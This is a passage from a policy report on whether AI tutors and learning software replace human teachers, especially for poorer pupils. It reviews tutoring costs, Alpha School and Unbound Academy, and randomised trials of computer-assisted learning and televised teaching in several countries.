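They also object to how the government uses evidence. Its announcement cites research finding that one-to-one tutoring advances a pupil's learning by about five months. Chantler-Hicks (2026) points out in *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* that this research was about tutoring by teachers, teaching assistants and other adults. Becky Francis, who runs the EEF, described the evidence on AI tutoring as "in its infancy". Kenney reports that human tutors have raised concerns about risks to children's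 safety and the lack of oversight. Korbey reports that most teachers in a survey by the NEU, a teaching union, did not support the plan, although three-quarters were using AI in their own work.

Both sides have a point. AI did not end the National Tutoring Programme, which closed well over a year before ministers announced the AI tutors. But AI can also be a substitute if it takes the place of human teaching that pupils would otherwise have had. A government that wants to narrow the gap between rich and poor pupils might have brought human tutoring back if there had been no cheaper option. We can't know whether it would have, but we can estimate how much money is at stake.

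The EEF found that tutoring works best in half-hour sessions, three to five times a week, for up to ten weeks. Third Space says a private tutor costs £45 or more a session, and it charges a secondary school £5,000 a year for Skye. England has roughly 3,500 state secondary schools.

| Tutoring for 450,000 pupils | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one with a person | 30 sessions at £45 | £608 million |
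| A person with groups of three | The same price shared by three pupils | £203 million |
| An AI maths tutor | £5,000 for each of 3,500 schools | £17.5 million |

These numbers are rough and favour AI. The £45 figure comes from a company that sells the AI alternative, and half an hour of human tutoring may well cost less. The AI price covers only one subject and leaves out devices and supervision. Even so, human tutoring would cost at least ten times as much, and a finance minister told that the £17.5 million version gives poorer children "one-to-one tutoring" has little reason to find £203 million for human tutors.

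Once the tools reach schools, a better test will be whether those schools spend as much on human tutors as they did before.

### American states and districts

Several American states are spending millions of dollars on AI tutors, according to LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (2026). One of the best known is Amira, an animated character that listens to children read aloud and responds to their mistakes. New Mexico, one of the poorest states, requires schools to use Amira three times a year to assess reading from kindergarten to second grade.

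Parents there objected to Amira recording their children's voices, and wanted to know how long the company keeps the recordings and what it does with them. Amira says it does not use them for commercial purposes. The state has since let districts choose a different assessment. In August Las Cruces, a poorer school district, turned off the recording feature, offered a test on paper and said it would replace Amira's tutoring with monitoring and support from teachers.

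New Mexico's requirement covers testing, and there is no sign that the state cut reading teachers or tutors to pay for it. But money a state spends on Amira can't go to human tutors. Susanna Loeb, who runs NSSA, Stanford's tutoring centre, said there was no solid research showing that AI tutoring can work at scale in the United States, where few pupils use it much.

American schools have lost two of their biggest online suppliers of human tutoring. FEV Tutor shut down in early 2025, and Varsity Tutors for Schools followed in 2026. The 74's *Major Virtual Tutoring Provider Shuts Down; Experts Cite Lack of Evidence* cites the end of federal pandemic aid and districts' demand for proof of results that Varsity could not provide, not AI. Varsity's parent company is going back to selling directly to parents and college students, where it expects better returns. That move resembles the prediction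 that human tutors will leave schools to work for families who can pay. Louisiana and Massachusetts continue to fund intensive tutoring.

Charities could also bring AI tutors to poorer schools sooner than the schools' own budgets would allow. In September the Gates Foundation committed $400 million to AI in education in the United States and abroad. According to *The Gates Foundation is spending $400 million on AI in schools* (Lake, 2026), the foundation says it will test the tools in schools with many low-income pupils, train the teachers and pay for independent evaluation before expanding. This is more cautious than a school buying software because a teacher has left, but it means poorer pupils will be the first to try the tools.

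### Poorer countries

Developers of AI tutors for poorer countries mostly describe them as help for teachers. EdTech Hub's *AI Tutors and Teaching* (2025) reports on a panel that discussed tools such as Rori, from the school network Rising Academies, and material that RobotsMali produces in Bambara, a language of Mali. The panellists opposed replacing teachers. They expected teachers to move from mainly providing information to guiding pupils in using AI and giving them emotional support.

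That is closer to replacement than it sounds, because a teacher who walks around the room while Rori explains fractions has handed over part of the teaching. We can learn from the panel what people in the field intend, but not how many teachers a government has decided not to hire. Replacement would probably take that form in countries that are already short of teachers.

### Districts that have restricted AI

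The two largest school districts in the United States, where most pupils come from low-income families, have moved to restrict pupils' use of AI. On 2 September New York City announced a one-year pause on generative AI use by pupils from nursery to eighth grade (about age 13). Lake puts the number affected at nearly 600,000, or roughly two-thirds of the city's pupils. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all of its pupils the same month, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

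These rules bar pupils from using generative AI, so for now schools can't replace teachers with generative AI tutors for a very large number of poorer children. The New York pause is temporary, though, and the city will spend the year studying the technology. The pause also applies only to generative AI, so older practice software could still take up part of a lesson.

The restrictions in New York and Las Cruces weaken the earlier argument that schools with richer parents face more pressure to keep human teachers, because both places serve many poor families. *What an abandoned plan for a robot TA means for AI* (Norden, 2026) reports that another American city paused a plan to put a humanoid robot in its schools after a public backlash. People protest about a robot, or about recordings of their children's voices, because they can see what is happening, but it is much harder to organise a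 protest about a tutoring contract that a school doesn't renew.

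## Do affluent families choose people over software?

Families in England and Wales were hiring private tutors at about the same rate in 2025 as in 2022, before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. According to the Sutton Trust's *Private Tutoring 2026* (2026), 11% of state secondary school pupils had a private tutor in the year of the survey in both years. The gap between rich and poor also hardly changed. Thirty per cent of pupils from the best-off households had had a private tutor at some point, compared with 23% from the worst-off. Before the pandemic, the figures were 28% and 21%.

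A gap of seven points is smaller than the prediction might suggest. It probably understates the advantage of affluent children, because the survey left out private schools and counted a pupil who had three lessons the same as one who had a weekly tutor for years. An older study by the Sutton Trust and University College London found a wider gap. About 32% of pupils from the best-off households had private tutoring in Year 10 or 11 (ages 14 to 16), against 18% of all pupils. Many poorer families also pay for tutors. In deprived areas, 65% of Black pupils and 43% of Asian pupils had had a tutor, but only 10% of white pupils, so income explains only part of who hires one.

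These figures show no sign that poorer families are dropping human tutors for AI. The share of pupils from less affluent homes who had had a private tutor rose by three percentage points in 2025, according to the Morning Star's *New study shows unequal access to tutoring* (2026), though a change that small could be chance. But these pupils seem to have lost tutoring at school. In 2022, when the government was still subsidising it, 34% of the worst-off pupils had extra tuition at school, compared with 22% of the best-off. By 2025 the figures were 22% and 19%. The questions may have changed between the two surveys, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

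South Korea is a better place to look for a change, because most children there take private lessons, many of them at cram schools. Participation reached a record 80% of pupils in 2024 (Korea Times, 2025), then fell to 75.7% in 2025, when total spending also fell by 5.7%. Officials and the main teachers' federation offer explanations that don't involve AI. The Financial News' *Households Earning 8 Million Won a Month Spend 662,000 Won* (2026) reports that officials put the fall down to fewer pupils and better public provision, such as after-school programmes. The same newspaper's *Ministry says "private education spending has begun to fall"* (2026) reports that the federation thinks families ran out of money.

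Poorer Korean families gave up private lessons faster than richer ones. Among households earning less than 3 million won a month, the share of pupils taking lessons fell by 5.3 percentage points to 52.8%. Among those earning 8 million won or more, it fell by 2.6 points to 84.9%, and these households spent 3.4 times as much per pupil. Richer children therefore kept more of their human teaching, but the figures don't show whether some poorer families replaced lessons with a chatbot or simply stopped paying for them.

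Neither country's survey is a strong test, because both end in 2025 and would still count a family as having a tutor if it booked fewer sessions. There is less evidence from the United States. Varsity Tutors has returned to selling directly to families, which suggests that its parent company doesn't expect them to switch to AI soon. That expectation could be wrong, and it isn't evidence of what families on different incomes buy.

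### Rich parents who pay for software

Some wealthy parents pay a great deal for their children to learn from software. Most campuses of Alpha School, an American private chain, charge between $40,000 and $75,000 a year (Randolph, 2026, *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids*). Pupils spend about two hours a day on core subjects with what Alpha calls an AI tutor, and the afternoon in workshops on skills such as public speaking. The adults, called guides, get to know pupils and motivate them but do not plan lessons or grade homework. One mother, a venture capitalist, said that leaving AI out of school does children "a disservice" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Wealthy parents are buying their kids $75,000 AI schooling with guardrails*).

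The most detailed account of the school comes from an anonymous parent who moved across the country so that three children could attend an Alpha campus near Austin, Texas. In a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2025), the parent describes a morning of eight to twelve short lessons. A typical lesson is a video followed by practice problems in a commercial program such as IXL, which marks each answer immediately. The platform had no generative AI then, so it was closer to computer-assisted learning than to the tutors governments are now commissioning. Alpha has since hired learning scientists to train AI models for it. A child who kept making mistakes had to book a video call with a remote teacher, usually in Brazil. The parent's daughter had more than one call a week.

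Alpha's private campuses had one guide for every five pupils. The parent's previous private school, a highly selective one, had about ten pupils per teacher, and the local public school had 25 or more. Alpha paid associate guides $60,000 a year, full guides $100,000 and head guides $150,000. One full guide for five pupils costs $20,000 per pupil, half of a $40,000 fee. So these parents have accepted software in place of subject teachers, but they are paying for more adult attention than almost any ordinary school provides.

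It's much harder to tell how well the children learn. Alpha promises that they will learn twice as fast as their peers. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) summarises internal data that the New York Times obtained, which show that only 42% of pupils met that goal in both maths and reading. About half missed it in maths.

A pupil can miss Alpha's goal without having learned less than they would have elsewhere. Piper (2026) explains in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers* that Alpha sets the goal at twice the gain of the middle pupil with the same starting score on a standard test. If the middle gain for a third grader is 7 points, the goal is 14, and a child who gained 13 would miss it despite doing far better than average. Among older pupils, the measure can instead exaggerate learning. The middle gain for a strong ninth-grade reader is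 only 0.23 points in a school year, so a pupil who gained 2 points, which could easily happen by chance, would appear to have learned almost nine times as fast as normal. Alpha also gives pupils large prizes for doing well on the tests.

Alpha also chooses its private pupils carefully. In *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, Meyer reviewed its application pages and interviews with its staff, and found that applicants visit for a trial day and must want to attend, be "coachable" and fall within "a typical range of ability and independence". They must also never have been suspended or expelled for their behaviour. About four-fifths of Alpha's private pupils scored above the national median in maths last autumn. Of the rest, only 37% met the maths goal by winter. Alpha has not released the data behind its claims, and without a comparison with similar children at other schools, outsiders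 cannot separate the software's effect from those of the guides, the prizes and the choice of pupils.

### What happens as the price falls

The founders say they want to reach a billion children, which would require something much cheaper. They have tried several versions, including a private campus in the poor Texan border city of Brownsville that charges $10,000. They told Arkansas officials in Unbound Academy's *2024 Charter School Application* (2024) that low-income pupils at the campus had risen from the 31st to the 84th percentile in maths. Experts who examined the published Brownsville results for the Texas Tribune (2026) said the results lacked the detailed scores needed to show growth for all pupils. Other reporters have described families leaving the campus after their children fell behind or became anxious, which Alpha disputes.

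The clearest comparison is with Unbound Academy, a free online charter school that opened in Arizona in autumn 2025 with the same teaching model. In its application to the state, Unbound planned for one guide to 33 pupils, according to Education Week (2025), while the parent in Austin put the ratio there at one to 20. If each guide divided a six-hour day equally among the pupils, each pupil would get about 11 minutes at Unbound and 18 minutes in Austin. Unbound offers licensed teachers $60,000 a year to work as associate guides, according to its *Join our team* page.

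| Version | Fee | Pupils per guide | Guide's pay per pupil | Each pupil's share of the guide's day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha private campus | $40,000 | 5 | $20,000 | 72 minutes |
| Unbound, by the parent's figure | Free | 20 | $3,000 | 18 minutes |
| Unbound, by its application | Free | 33 | $1,818 | 11 minutes |

An Alpha pupil's share of adult time is four to seven times as large as an Unbound pupil's. In an ordinary class of 25, each pupil's share would be about 14 minutes, so Unbound may not provide much less adult time than a normal public school. But Unbound's guides work with pupils through a screen, and co-founder MacKenzie Price told Education Week that "they're not teaching math".

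Unbound's first results were poor. Meyer, who has a connection to the education company Amplify, found them in a slideshow for the school's board.

| Pupils reaching proficiency, 2025–26 | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Unbound's target | 60% | 65% |
| Arizona average | 34% | 42% |
| Unbound's result | 10% | 28% |

Meyer concludes that it is much easier to select successful pupils than to make them, but accepts that Unbound's pupils may have started further behind than the school expected. The results don't show that more guides would have fixed the problem, because Unbound also differs from Alpha by teaching online and having to admit children whom Alpha could turn away.

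An early trial of a home-school version offers another hint that the adults matter. According to the parent in Austin, children at home used the platform for about the intended two hours a day but progressed at the normal rate, while Alpha reports at least double that rate on its campuses. Normal progress would still be respectable for two hours' work a day. But the trial can't isolate the effect of Alpha's guides, because the children at home were different children and also lacked Alpha's prizes and classmates.

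The model has also produced poor results at an in-person public school. Alpha worked with Texas Preparatory School, an Austin charter school already facing closure over low scores and failed audits. An Alpha leader told state officials that 50% to 60% of the school's pupils were now passing state exams. The Texas Tribune found that the share passing had risen only from 19% to 21%, and that the share working at grade level had dropped from 10% to zero. A school in that much trouble is a hard test of any teaching method, but the results contradict Alpha's claim.

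State officials have so far blocked most attempts to open free versions of Alpha's schools. By this spring, Alpha had applied for charters in at least ten states, and only Arizona had approved one. In all six states where the Texas Tribune could confirm an application, officials worried about what would happen to teachers. Texas refused Alpha a charter, then accepted most of its private campuses in the state into a new voucher program, which helps pay private school fees without requiring schools to show that their teaching works.

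Alpha also supplies its software to public schools. More than 2,600 public school pupils in Texas and South Carolina now use its platform, compared with about 1,500 pupils at its private campuses. The superintendent in Houston, where two schools are trying it, said pupils were spending longer on the apps than planned and losing time for other activities. Poorer schools may find it especially hard to copy the human half of the model. Huriya Jabbar, a professor of education policy, told Osmonbekov that high staff turnover gets in the way, because a school can train somebody to help pupils use AI well and then lose them within a year.

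### What parents want

The evidence on why parents choose Alpha is anecdotal, and their reasons vary. The venture capitalist wanted her daughter to become good at using AI. The parent in Austin wanted faster academic progress after a bad experience at an elite school. Piper thinks that much of the appeal is a rich, ambitious and tech-savvy group of classmates, and found that many parents loved the school even though they knew its marketing exaggerated. These accounts don't show what affluent parents in general prefer, because those who dislike the idea don't enrol their children. Alpha also enrols only a tiny share of the country's millions of private school pupils.

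The claim that rich parents prefer schools without screens has the same weakness, since it rests on anecdotes like Bowles's Waldorf school. The best survey evidence is Campos and Singleton's finding that private schools had done less than public schools to organise themselves around AI. But they surveyed principals, not parents, and a private school may lack an AI policy or training because it is small rather than because its parents object.

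Bowles's stronger claim, that the rich avoid screens, is therefore wrong about some rich families and unproven about the rest. Trucano's weaker claim, that they have people as well as technology, fits the evidence better. A nearly screen-free school needs people to do all of the teaching, and Alpha employs one adult for every five pupils even though software does most of the teaching there. Parents at both kinds of school pay for a lot of adult attention. If AI tutors spread to both rich and poor schools, the divide is more likely to be in how many adults work alongside the AI than in whether pupils are taught by AI or by people.

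## What happens to learning when software takes over teaching time?

When software replaces an hour of teaching, pupils gain what they learn from the software and lose what they would have learned from the teacher. Here, *s* is how much an average pupil learns from an hour of software, *h* is how much the pupil learns from an hour with the teacher, and *t* is the number of hours replaced.

- If the software replaces the teacher, the change in learning is *t* × (*s* − *h*).
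- If the software is a supplement, the change in learning is *t* × *s*.

Suppose 20 hours of software raise a pupil's maths score by 0.03 SD, and 20 hours with the teacher raise it by 0.04 SD. If a school adds 80 hours of software over a year, or about two hours a week, its pupils gain 0.12 SD (4 × 0.03). If the software instead replaces 80 hours of the teacher's lessons, they score 0.04 SD lower than they would have with the teacher (4 × (0.03 − 0.04) = −0.04). With a weak teacher, whose lessons add only 0.02 SD per 20 hours, the same swap raises scores by 0.04 SD.

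The supplement adds 0.12 SD however good the teacher is, because its formula doesn't include *h*. A successful after-school trial therefore isn't enough to decide whether a school should replace lessons with the same software. The formula slightly overstates the benefit of supplements, since a child who spends an hour on software after school may skip some homework.

The eightieth hour of software probably teaches less than the first, because pupils get bored and do the most useful exercises early on. So far the example has treated every hour as equal. If the four blocks of 20 hours instead add 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 and 0 SD, the total is still 0.12 SD, but the best amount of software is now much less than 80 hours.

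| Hours of software | Pupils learn from it | Effect if it replaces lessons worth 0.04 SD per 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.06 SD | +0.02 SD |
| 40 | 0.10 SD | +0.02 SD |
| 60 | 0.12 SD | 0 |
| 80 | 0.12 SD | −0.04 SD |

A researcher who tested only 60 hours would find no effect and might reject the software, although 20 hours would have helped. If the researcher instead tested 20 hours and multiplied the gain by four, they would expect 80 hours to raise scores by 0.08 SD, when pupils would lose 0.04 SD.

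The main experiments on this question took place between 2004 and 2020, before generative AI tutors existed, and tested an older kind of practice software called computer-assisted learning. Pupils may learn more or less from an hour with a generative tutor, and newer trials have begun to measure this, but a school that replaces lessons with such a tutor still has to subtract *h*.

### The same software during and after school

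Linden (2008), in *Complement or Substitute?*, tested a maths program in the Indian state of Gujarat, both as a replacement for regular teaching and as an addition to it. The schools were run by Gyan Shala, a charity project that taught children from poor families for three hours a day. Its teachers were local women who needed only to have passed tenth grade, which was too little schooling for a job in a government school. But the charity supervised them closely and trained them to follow a curriculum scripted in 15-minute blocks.

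The software ran on old donated computers. Two children shared each computer, working on separate halves of the screen, one with the keyboard and the other with the mouse. The exercises roughly followed the day's maths lesson and did not adjust to each child's level. The teacher only had to switch the machines on and send children to them in batches.

Gyan Shala had planned to offer the program outside school hours, but local administrators in two areas decided to run it during school, so the trial there tested the software as a replacement for teaching. Linden randomly chose 11 of 23 schools to get the software, which took up a third of the school day for the second half of the 2004–05 school year. Pupils in those schools finished 0.57 SD behind pupils in the other schools in maths, equivalent to falling from the 50th percentile to the 28th.

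The next year, 19 of 37 schools elsewhere got the program for a full year, before or after school. Their pupils finished 0.28 standard deviations (SD) ahead in maths. This average gain was statistically significant under only one of Linden's two methods, but the weakest and oldest pupils gained more, between 0.4 and 0.69 SD.

We can put both results into the formulas to estimate roughly what the pupils lost. If pupils learned as much per hour in both years, half a year of the software was worth about 0.14 SD. To end up 0.57 SD behind, they must have missed lessons worth about 0.71 SD, or five times as much. That ratio is uncertain, because the two versions ran in different towns and years and Linden did not randomise between them. But such a large loss is hard to explain unless the lessons were much better than the software.

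Pupils in ordinary government schools in the same state did much better with software. Banerjee, Duflo and Linden, in *Computer-assisted learning*, studied a program that gave fourth graders in the city of Vadodara two hours of shared computer time a week to play maths games, with one hour taken from the school day. Linden reports a gain of 0.47 standard deviations.

Vadodara's pupils probably gave up less learning when software replaced their lessons. When an independent team gave both groups the same test, Gyan Shala's third graders outscored Vadodara's fourth graders in almost every subject. Linden points out that the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Vadodara's games also covered material from the first three grades, so children who had fallen behind could catch up, while Gyan Shala's exercises followed the current lesson.

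Other trials of replacement have mostly been disappointing. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) lists several, including a large Khan Academy programme in Brazil that had no significant effect and a blended programme in India that did harm. In Pakistan, video lessons raised scores when the programme also trained and involved teachers, and lowered them when it didn't. Results from the United States are mixed. Linden cites an evaluation of several programmes that found no effect on maths or reading, and another in which algebra software raised scores by 0.17 SD.

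A finding of "no effect" means something different when software replaces lessons than when it adds to them. If an after-school program has no effect, pupils learned nothing measurable from it, but if software replaces lessons and scores stay the same, pupils learned about as much from it as they would have from the teacher. A school short of money could treat that as good news, since the software is cheaper.

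### More software, less benefit

Bettinger, Fairlie and colleagues (2022), in *Diminishing Marginal Returns to Computer-Assisted Learning*, tested whether the benefit of learning software falls as pupils spend more time on it. They randomly assigned one third-grade class from each of 343 Russian schools, about 6,000 pupils in total, to one of three groups. The first group did 20 to 25 minutes of maths and the same amount of Russian on a computer each week. The second did twice as much of each, and the third did ordinary homework on paper. Total homework time was about the same in all three groups, so the software replaced paper exercises instead of adding to them.

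Using the software for either 20 or 40 minutes a week raised maths scores by about 0.1 SD. The first 20 minutes were better than paper homework, and the next 20 were about as good. Pupils reported about 43 minutes of maths homework a week, so 40 minutes of software would have replaced nearly all of it. In Russian, 20 minutes a week may have raised scores slightly, by about 0.05 SD, but 40 minutes had no effect, so the second 20 minutes seem to have cancelled out the gain from the first.

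Boredom is one possible explanation. Pupils on the smaller dose said they were more interested in both subjects than pupils who did their homework on paper, and doubling the dose shrank that difference. Another possibility is that pupils assigned the double dose didn't do all of it. The software company could not supply complete records of use, so Bettinger and colleagues relied on teachers, who said they had mostly followed the instructions.

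This trial is good evidence that a little software can help while a lot adds nothing. It is weak evidence about replacing teachers, because the software did not replace any lessons. It is probably easier for software to improve on arithmetic homework than on teaching by a competent adult.

### Half the tutor's time

An American trial replaced part of a human tutor's time with software, which is closer to what poorer schools might do with an AI tutor. Saga Education, a charity, normally gives each tutor two pupils for a full period every day. Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues (2024) tested a cheaper version in *Can Technology Facilitate Scale?*, with four pupils per tutor. The tutor works with two pupils while the other two use ALEKS, a maths program that adapts to each pupil, and the pairs swap the next day.

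About 4,000 ninth graders in seven schools in Chicago and New York took part over two years, and around nine in ten came from low-income families. Students who attended at least one session gained 0.23 SD in maths, and the average gain for everyone offered a place was 0.19 SD. An earlier Chicago trial of Saga's daily tutoring found a gain of 0.28 SD for participants.

| | Tutor every day | Tutor and software on alternate days |
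|---|---|---|
| Pupils per tutor in each session | 2 | 4 |
| Cost per pupil | $3,500 | $2,200 |
| Gain for participants | 0.28 SD | 0.23 SD |
| Cost per SD | $12,500 | about $9,600 |

These results are impressive but less certain than they look in the table. The test scores come only from the first year's 2,000 or so pupils, because the pandemic cancelled the second year's exams, though maths grades halfway through the year rose by similar amounts in both years. The comparison with daily tutoring also relies on two separate trials. Bhatt and colleagues wanted to test both versions side by side but couldn't arrange it, so we don't know whether the swap lowers pupils' scores by 0.05 SD, by more, or not at all.

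The software also did not replace any maths lessons. Pupils kept their normal maths class and went to tutoring instead of an elective such as a foreign language or study hall. They got a lot more maths and adult attention than pupils with no tutor, but only half as much of a tutor's time as pupils tutored daily.

What a district does with the savings therefore matters a great deal. With $3.5 million it could tutor 1,000 pupils every day, or about 1,590 on alternate days. If the gains held up, the alternate-day option would produce about 30% more learning in total. A district that tutored only the original 1,000 pupils on alternate days could also say it had used technology to make tutoring affordable. It would save $1.3 million, but each pupil would learn slightly less than with daily tutoring.

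It isn't clear how much of the gain came from ALEKS. Bhatt and colleagues compared groups of pupils who used it for different amounts of time, and estimated that each extra hour raised scores by 0.007 SD. The average participant used it for 29 hours, which would account for 0.20 of the 0.23 SD gain and leave almost nothing for the tutor. That is hard to believe, given how well daily tutoring had worked without the software. Perhaps the groups with the best-run sessions used ALEKS more and also got better tutoring. The study had no group that saw a tutor on alternate days without using the software, so the effects of ALEKS and the tutoring can't be separated.

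Participants used ALEKS for only about two-thirds of the planned 45 hours, according to the records. Pupils with better grades and attendance used it more, even with an adult in the room. Still, pupils with low and high starting scores gained about the same from the programme as a whole.

### From an after-school centre to the school timetable

The best evidence that software can replace lessons and raise scores comes from Mindspark, a maths and language program used in India. It starts with a diagnostic test, then sets work at the level each pupil has reached, even if that is several grades below their class.

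Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian first tested the software as a supplement in *Disrupting Education?* (2017). They recruited 619 pupils from government middle schools in Delhi and held a lottery for free places at after-school centres. Sessions ran for 90 minutes, six days a week, with half the time on the software and half with a teaching assistant, who helped groups of 12 to 15 with homework and exam preparation. After four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.37 SD higher than losers in maths and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi, according to the final figures (Muralidharan et al., 2019). These are the effects of winning a place, and the average winner attended only 58% of sessions.

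The trial could not separate the effect of the software from the effects of the assistant and the extra time. But another programme in Delhi gave middle-school pupils more after-school group tutoring, without the software, and had no effect. Most of the gain therefore probably came from Mindspark.

The Delhi centres cost about $180 per pupil per year, which was too much for a state government. For a trial that began in 2017, Muralidharan and Singh worked with the government of Rajasthan and Mindspark's developer to move the software into the school day. They randomly chose 40 of 80 government schools to get computer labs. Each grade went to the lab for six periods a week, three for maths and three for Hindi.

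| | Delhi | Rajasthan |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils offered the software | About 300 who had applied | About 6,500, in whole classes |
| Time | Extra, after school | Equal to 25–50% of weekly maths and Hindi lessons |
| Adults | A teaching assistant | A lab assistant who did not teach, and the class teacher some of the time |
| Gain after 4–5 months | 0.37 SD in maths, 0.23 SD in Hindi | 0.15 SD in maths, 0.11 SD in Hindi |
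| Yearly cost per pupil | $180 | About $40 in each of the first two years |

Pupils in Rajasthan gained about half as much from the software as those in Delhi over a similar period, for less than a quarter of the yearly cost. After 18 months, the Rajasthan pupils were 0.22 SD ahead of pupils in the comparison schools in maths and 0.20 SD ahead in Hindi. The comparison pupils had improved by 0.47 SD in maths and 0.31 SD in Hindi in that time, so those with the software learned roughly 50% more in maths and two-thirds more in Hindi.

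Many schools made up for the lost lessons by taking time from other subjects, so the software did not purely replace teaching. In grades 6 to 8, total time for maths and Hindi rose by about 25%. To check whether the extra time explained the gains, Muralidharan and Singh looked only at classes whose total time matched that in a comparison school. The gains in those classes were almost the same. Scores in other subjects fell slightly, but by no more than chance could explain.

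The schools were also larger and better equipped than many in the state, since each needed room for a lab, so we can't infer from the result how Mindspark would do in a one-room village school. But the result shows that software can take over a large part of the timetable in an ordinary government school without lowering scores in the subjects it teaches.

### Why weak pupils had little to lose

Mindspark's diagnostic tests help explain why replacing lessons worked in Rajasthan and failed badly at Gyan Shala. The average eighth grader in Rajasthan was doing maths at a fourth-grade level, and individual pupils ranged from second-grade to eighth-grade level. Most teachers followed the eighth-grade textbook, which many of their pupils couldn't yet understand. In Delhi, the weakest third of pupils outside the programme seem to have learned almost nothing at school during the trial, so *h* was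 close to zero for them.

Mindspark did not raise marks in Rajasthan's school exams, which test the material for each grade. In the second year, over 97% of the maths questions it set eighth graders came from lower grades. Pupils were learning things they had missed years before, and had fewer lessons on what the exam would cover. Muralidharan and Singh kept grades 9 and 10 out of the trial partly to avoid cutting lessons on exam material, because exams in those grades matter much more to pupils' futures.

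If the benefit comes from setting work at the right level, the software should work less well without that feature. *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?*, by de Barros and Ganimian, tested this with 1,528 pupils in 15 other government schools in Rajasthan. All of them used Mindspark for maths. Half got work at their own level, and the other half got only exercises for their official grade.

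After nine months, the pupils with personalised work were 0.05 standard deviations ahead, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who started in the bottom quarter of their grade gained 0.22 standard deviations from the personalised work, although the evidence for that is only moderately strong.

Both groups used the software, so the trial can't show how Mindspark compares with a teacher, and the average result doesn't show that Mindspark is ineffective. The trial was also a weak test of personalisation. The typical pupil used Mindspark for a total of 329 minutes, or less than ten minutes a week, and the schools chose pupils by entrance exam, so fewer of them were probably far behind. The larger gain for the weakest pupils fits the idea that personalised work helps most when ordinary lessons are far too hard.

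These results give a struggling school in England or the United States little reason to cut maths lessons. Some of its pupils will also be years behind, and may gain from an hour of work at their own level. But a qualified teacher with a class of 25 is likely to be harder to replace than one whose lessons a third of the class can't follow. Software can more easily improve on the teaching it replaces where qualified teachers are scarce.

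### What happened when the adults left

After two years, the Rajasthan programme cut its lab assistants from one per school to one for every three or four schools. The assistants looked after the computers and helped pupils log in, but did not teach. Although each earned only about $150 a month, they were the programme's largest running cost apart from equipment.

Use of Mindspark quickly fell to about half the previous year's level. Staff running the programme saw this in the software's records and worked with the schools, and use recovered within about four months. Use over the whole year was about 15% lower. The estimated gain for the year fell from 0.14 to 0.10 SD in maths and from 0.12 to 0.07 SD in Hindi, though the trial was too small to rule out chance.

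Pupils seemed to learn as much from each hour on the software as before, but they spent fewer hours on it. This suggests that the assistants had mattered mainly because they got pupils to the computers and kept the machines working. Class teachers were supposed to go to the lab too, but observers found them there only about half the time. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Khan Academy in India in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*. They argue that organising schools so that pupils keep using the software productively is a bigger obstacle than the technology or the content.

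Poor supervision does more harm when software replaces lessons than when pupils use it after school. In either case, the school wastes some money if a pupil stares out of the window, but when the software has replaced a maths lesson, the pupil also misses that lesson.

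## Can technology stand in where qualified teachers are scarce?

The case for replacing teachers with technology is strongest where pupils now get little teaching. Even mediocre technology can help them learn more if their teacher is untrained, often absent, or teaching a hundred children at once, or if there is no school within reach.

These conditions are common. Johnston and Ksoll (2017), in *Effectiveness of Interactive Satellite-Transmitted Instruction*, cite figures from Ghana that show over half of primary teachers had no professional training in 2012, and teachers missed 27% of school days on average. If a class loses 27% of its lessons to these absences, a substitute available every day would match the teacher overall with lessons only 73% as good.

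The average class in Malawi has about 100 children, according to Joe Wolf, co-founder of the non-profit Imagine Worldwide, in International Education News' *Scaling and Adapting Tablet-Based Supplemental Learning in Malawi, Sierra Leone, and Tanzania*. More than 80% of pupils there can't read a single familiar word at the end of fourth grade, according to a figure cited in *Last Mile Education Technology* (Gray-Lobe et al., 2026).

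Secondary schools in thinly populated areas are especially hard to staff because they need a specialist for each subject. In a standard Mexican lower secondary school, for pupils aged about 12 to 15, six to eight teachers share each class. A village school with 76 pupils would have one teacher for every 13 pupils even if it hired only six specialists, compared with one for every 17 or 18 in an ordinary Mexican school. Few specialists also want to live in a remote village.

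### What the technology replaced

In 1968, Mexico introduced telesecundarias, or TV schools, where qualified teachers were scarce. Pupils attend class in person, and one generalist, called a monitor teacher, uses televised lessons to cover every subject in place of six to eight specialists. *Scaling Education to Marginalized Populations* (Fabregas and Navarro-Sola, 2025) describes how each hour starts with a televised lesson of about 15 minutes. Pupils then work from printed guides for 35 minutes while the monitor answers questions, leads discussion and marks their work.

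A TV school costs about half as much per pupil to run as a standard one. But recurring costs, mainly the pay of monitor teachers, still make up about 80% of the cost per pupil, even when the satellite dishes and television studios are included.

China also kept a teacher in the room. Between 2004 and 2007, the government installed satellite dishes, DVD players and computer rooms in rural schools and sent them lectures by some of the country's best teachers. Bianchi, Lu and Song (2020), in *The Effect of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development*, explain that the lecturers spoke slowly and repeated difficult points because rural pupils tended to be behind. In some lessons, the recordings replaced the local teacher's explanations, but the teacher still dealt with technical problems and kept the class working. Local teachers taught the other lessons themselves. The average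 middle-school pupil spent at least five hours a week using the new equipment, including both computer time and lectures.

In Ghana, the lessons were live. The Varkey Foundation, a British charity, set up two studios in the capital, Accra, and gave rural primary schools solar panels, projectors and webcams. In the first year, pupils had an hour of maths and an hour of English by satellite every day. A studio teacher taught about 12 classrooms at once, or nearly 500 children, and could see and talk to them.

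The adult in the Ghanaian classroom was usually one of the school's own maths or English teachers, who kept order and took over when the equipment failed. Observers found these teachers doing something useful for more than half of the broadcast, but teaching for only about 10% of it. The programme therefore made them what this report calls facilitators for two hours a day.

Malawi's tablet programme goes further in one respect, because a community volunteer can run the sessions instead of a teacher, according to Wolf. Each child works alone on a tablet with onecourse, a program that teaches reading and maths in the local language, Chichewa, and adapts to the child's level. The government put the tablets into 500 schools in 2023–24 and set aside 90 minutes a week for them.

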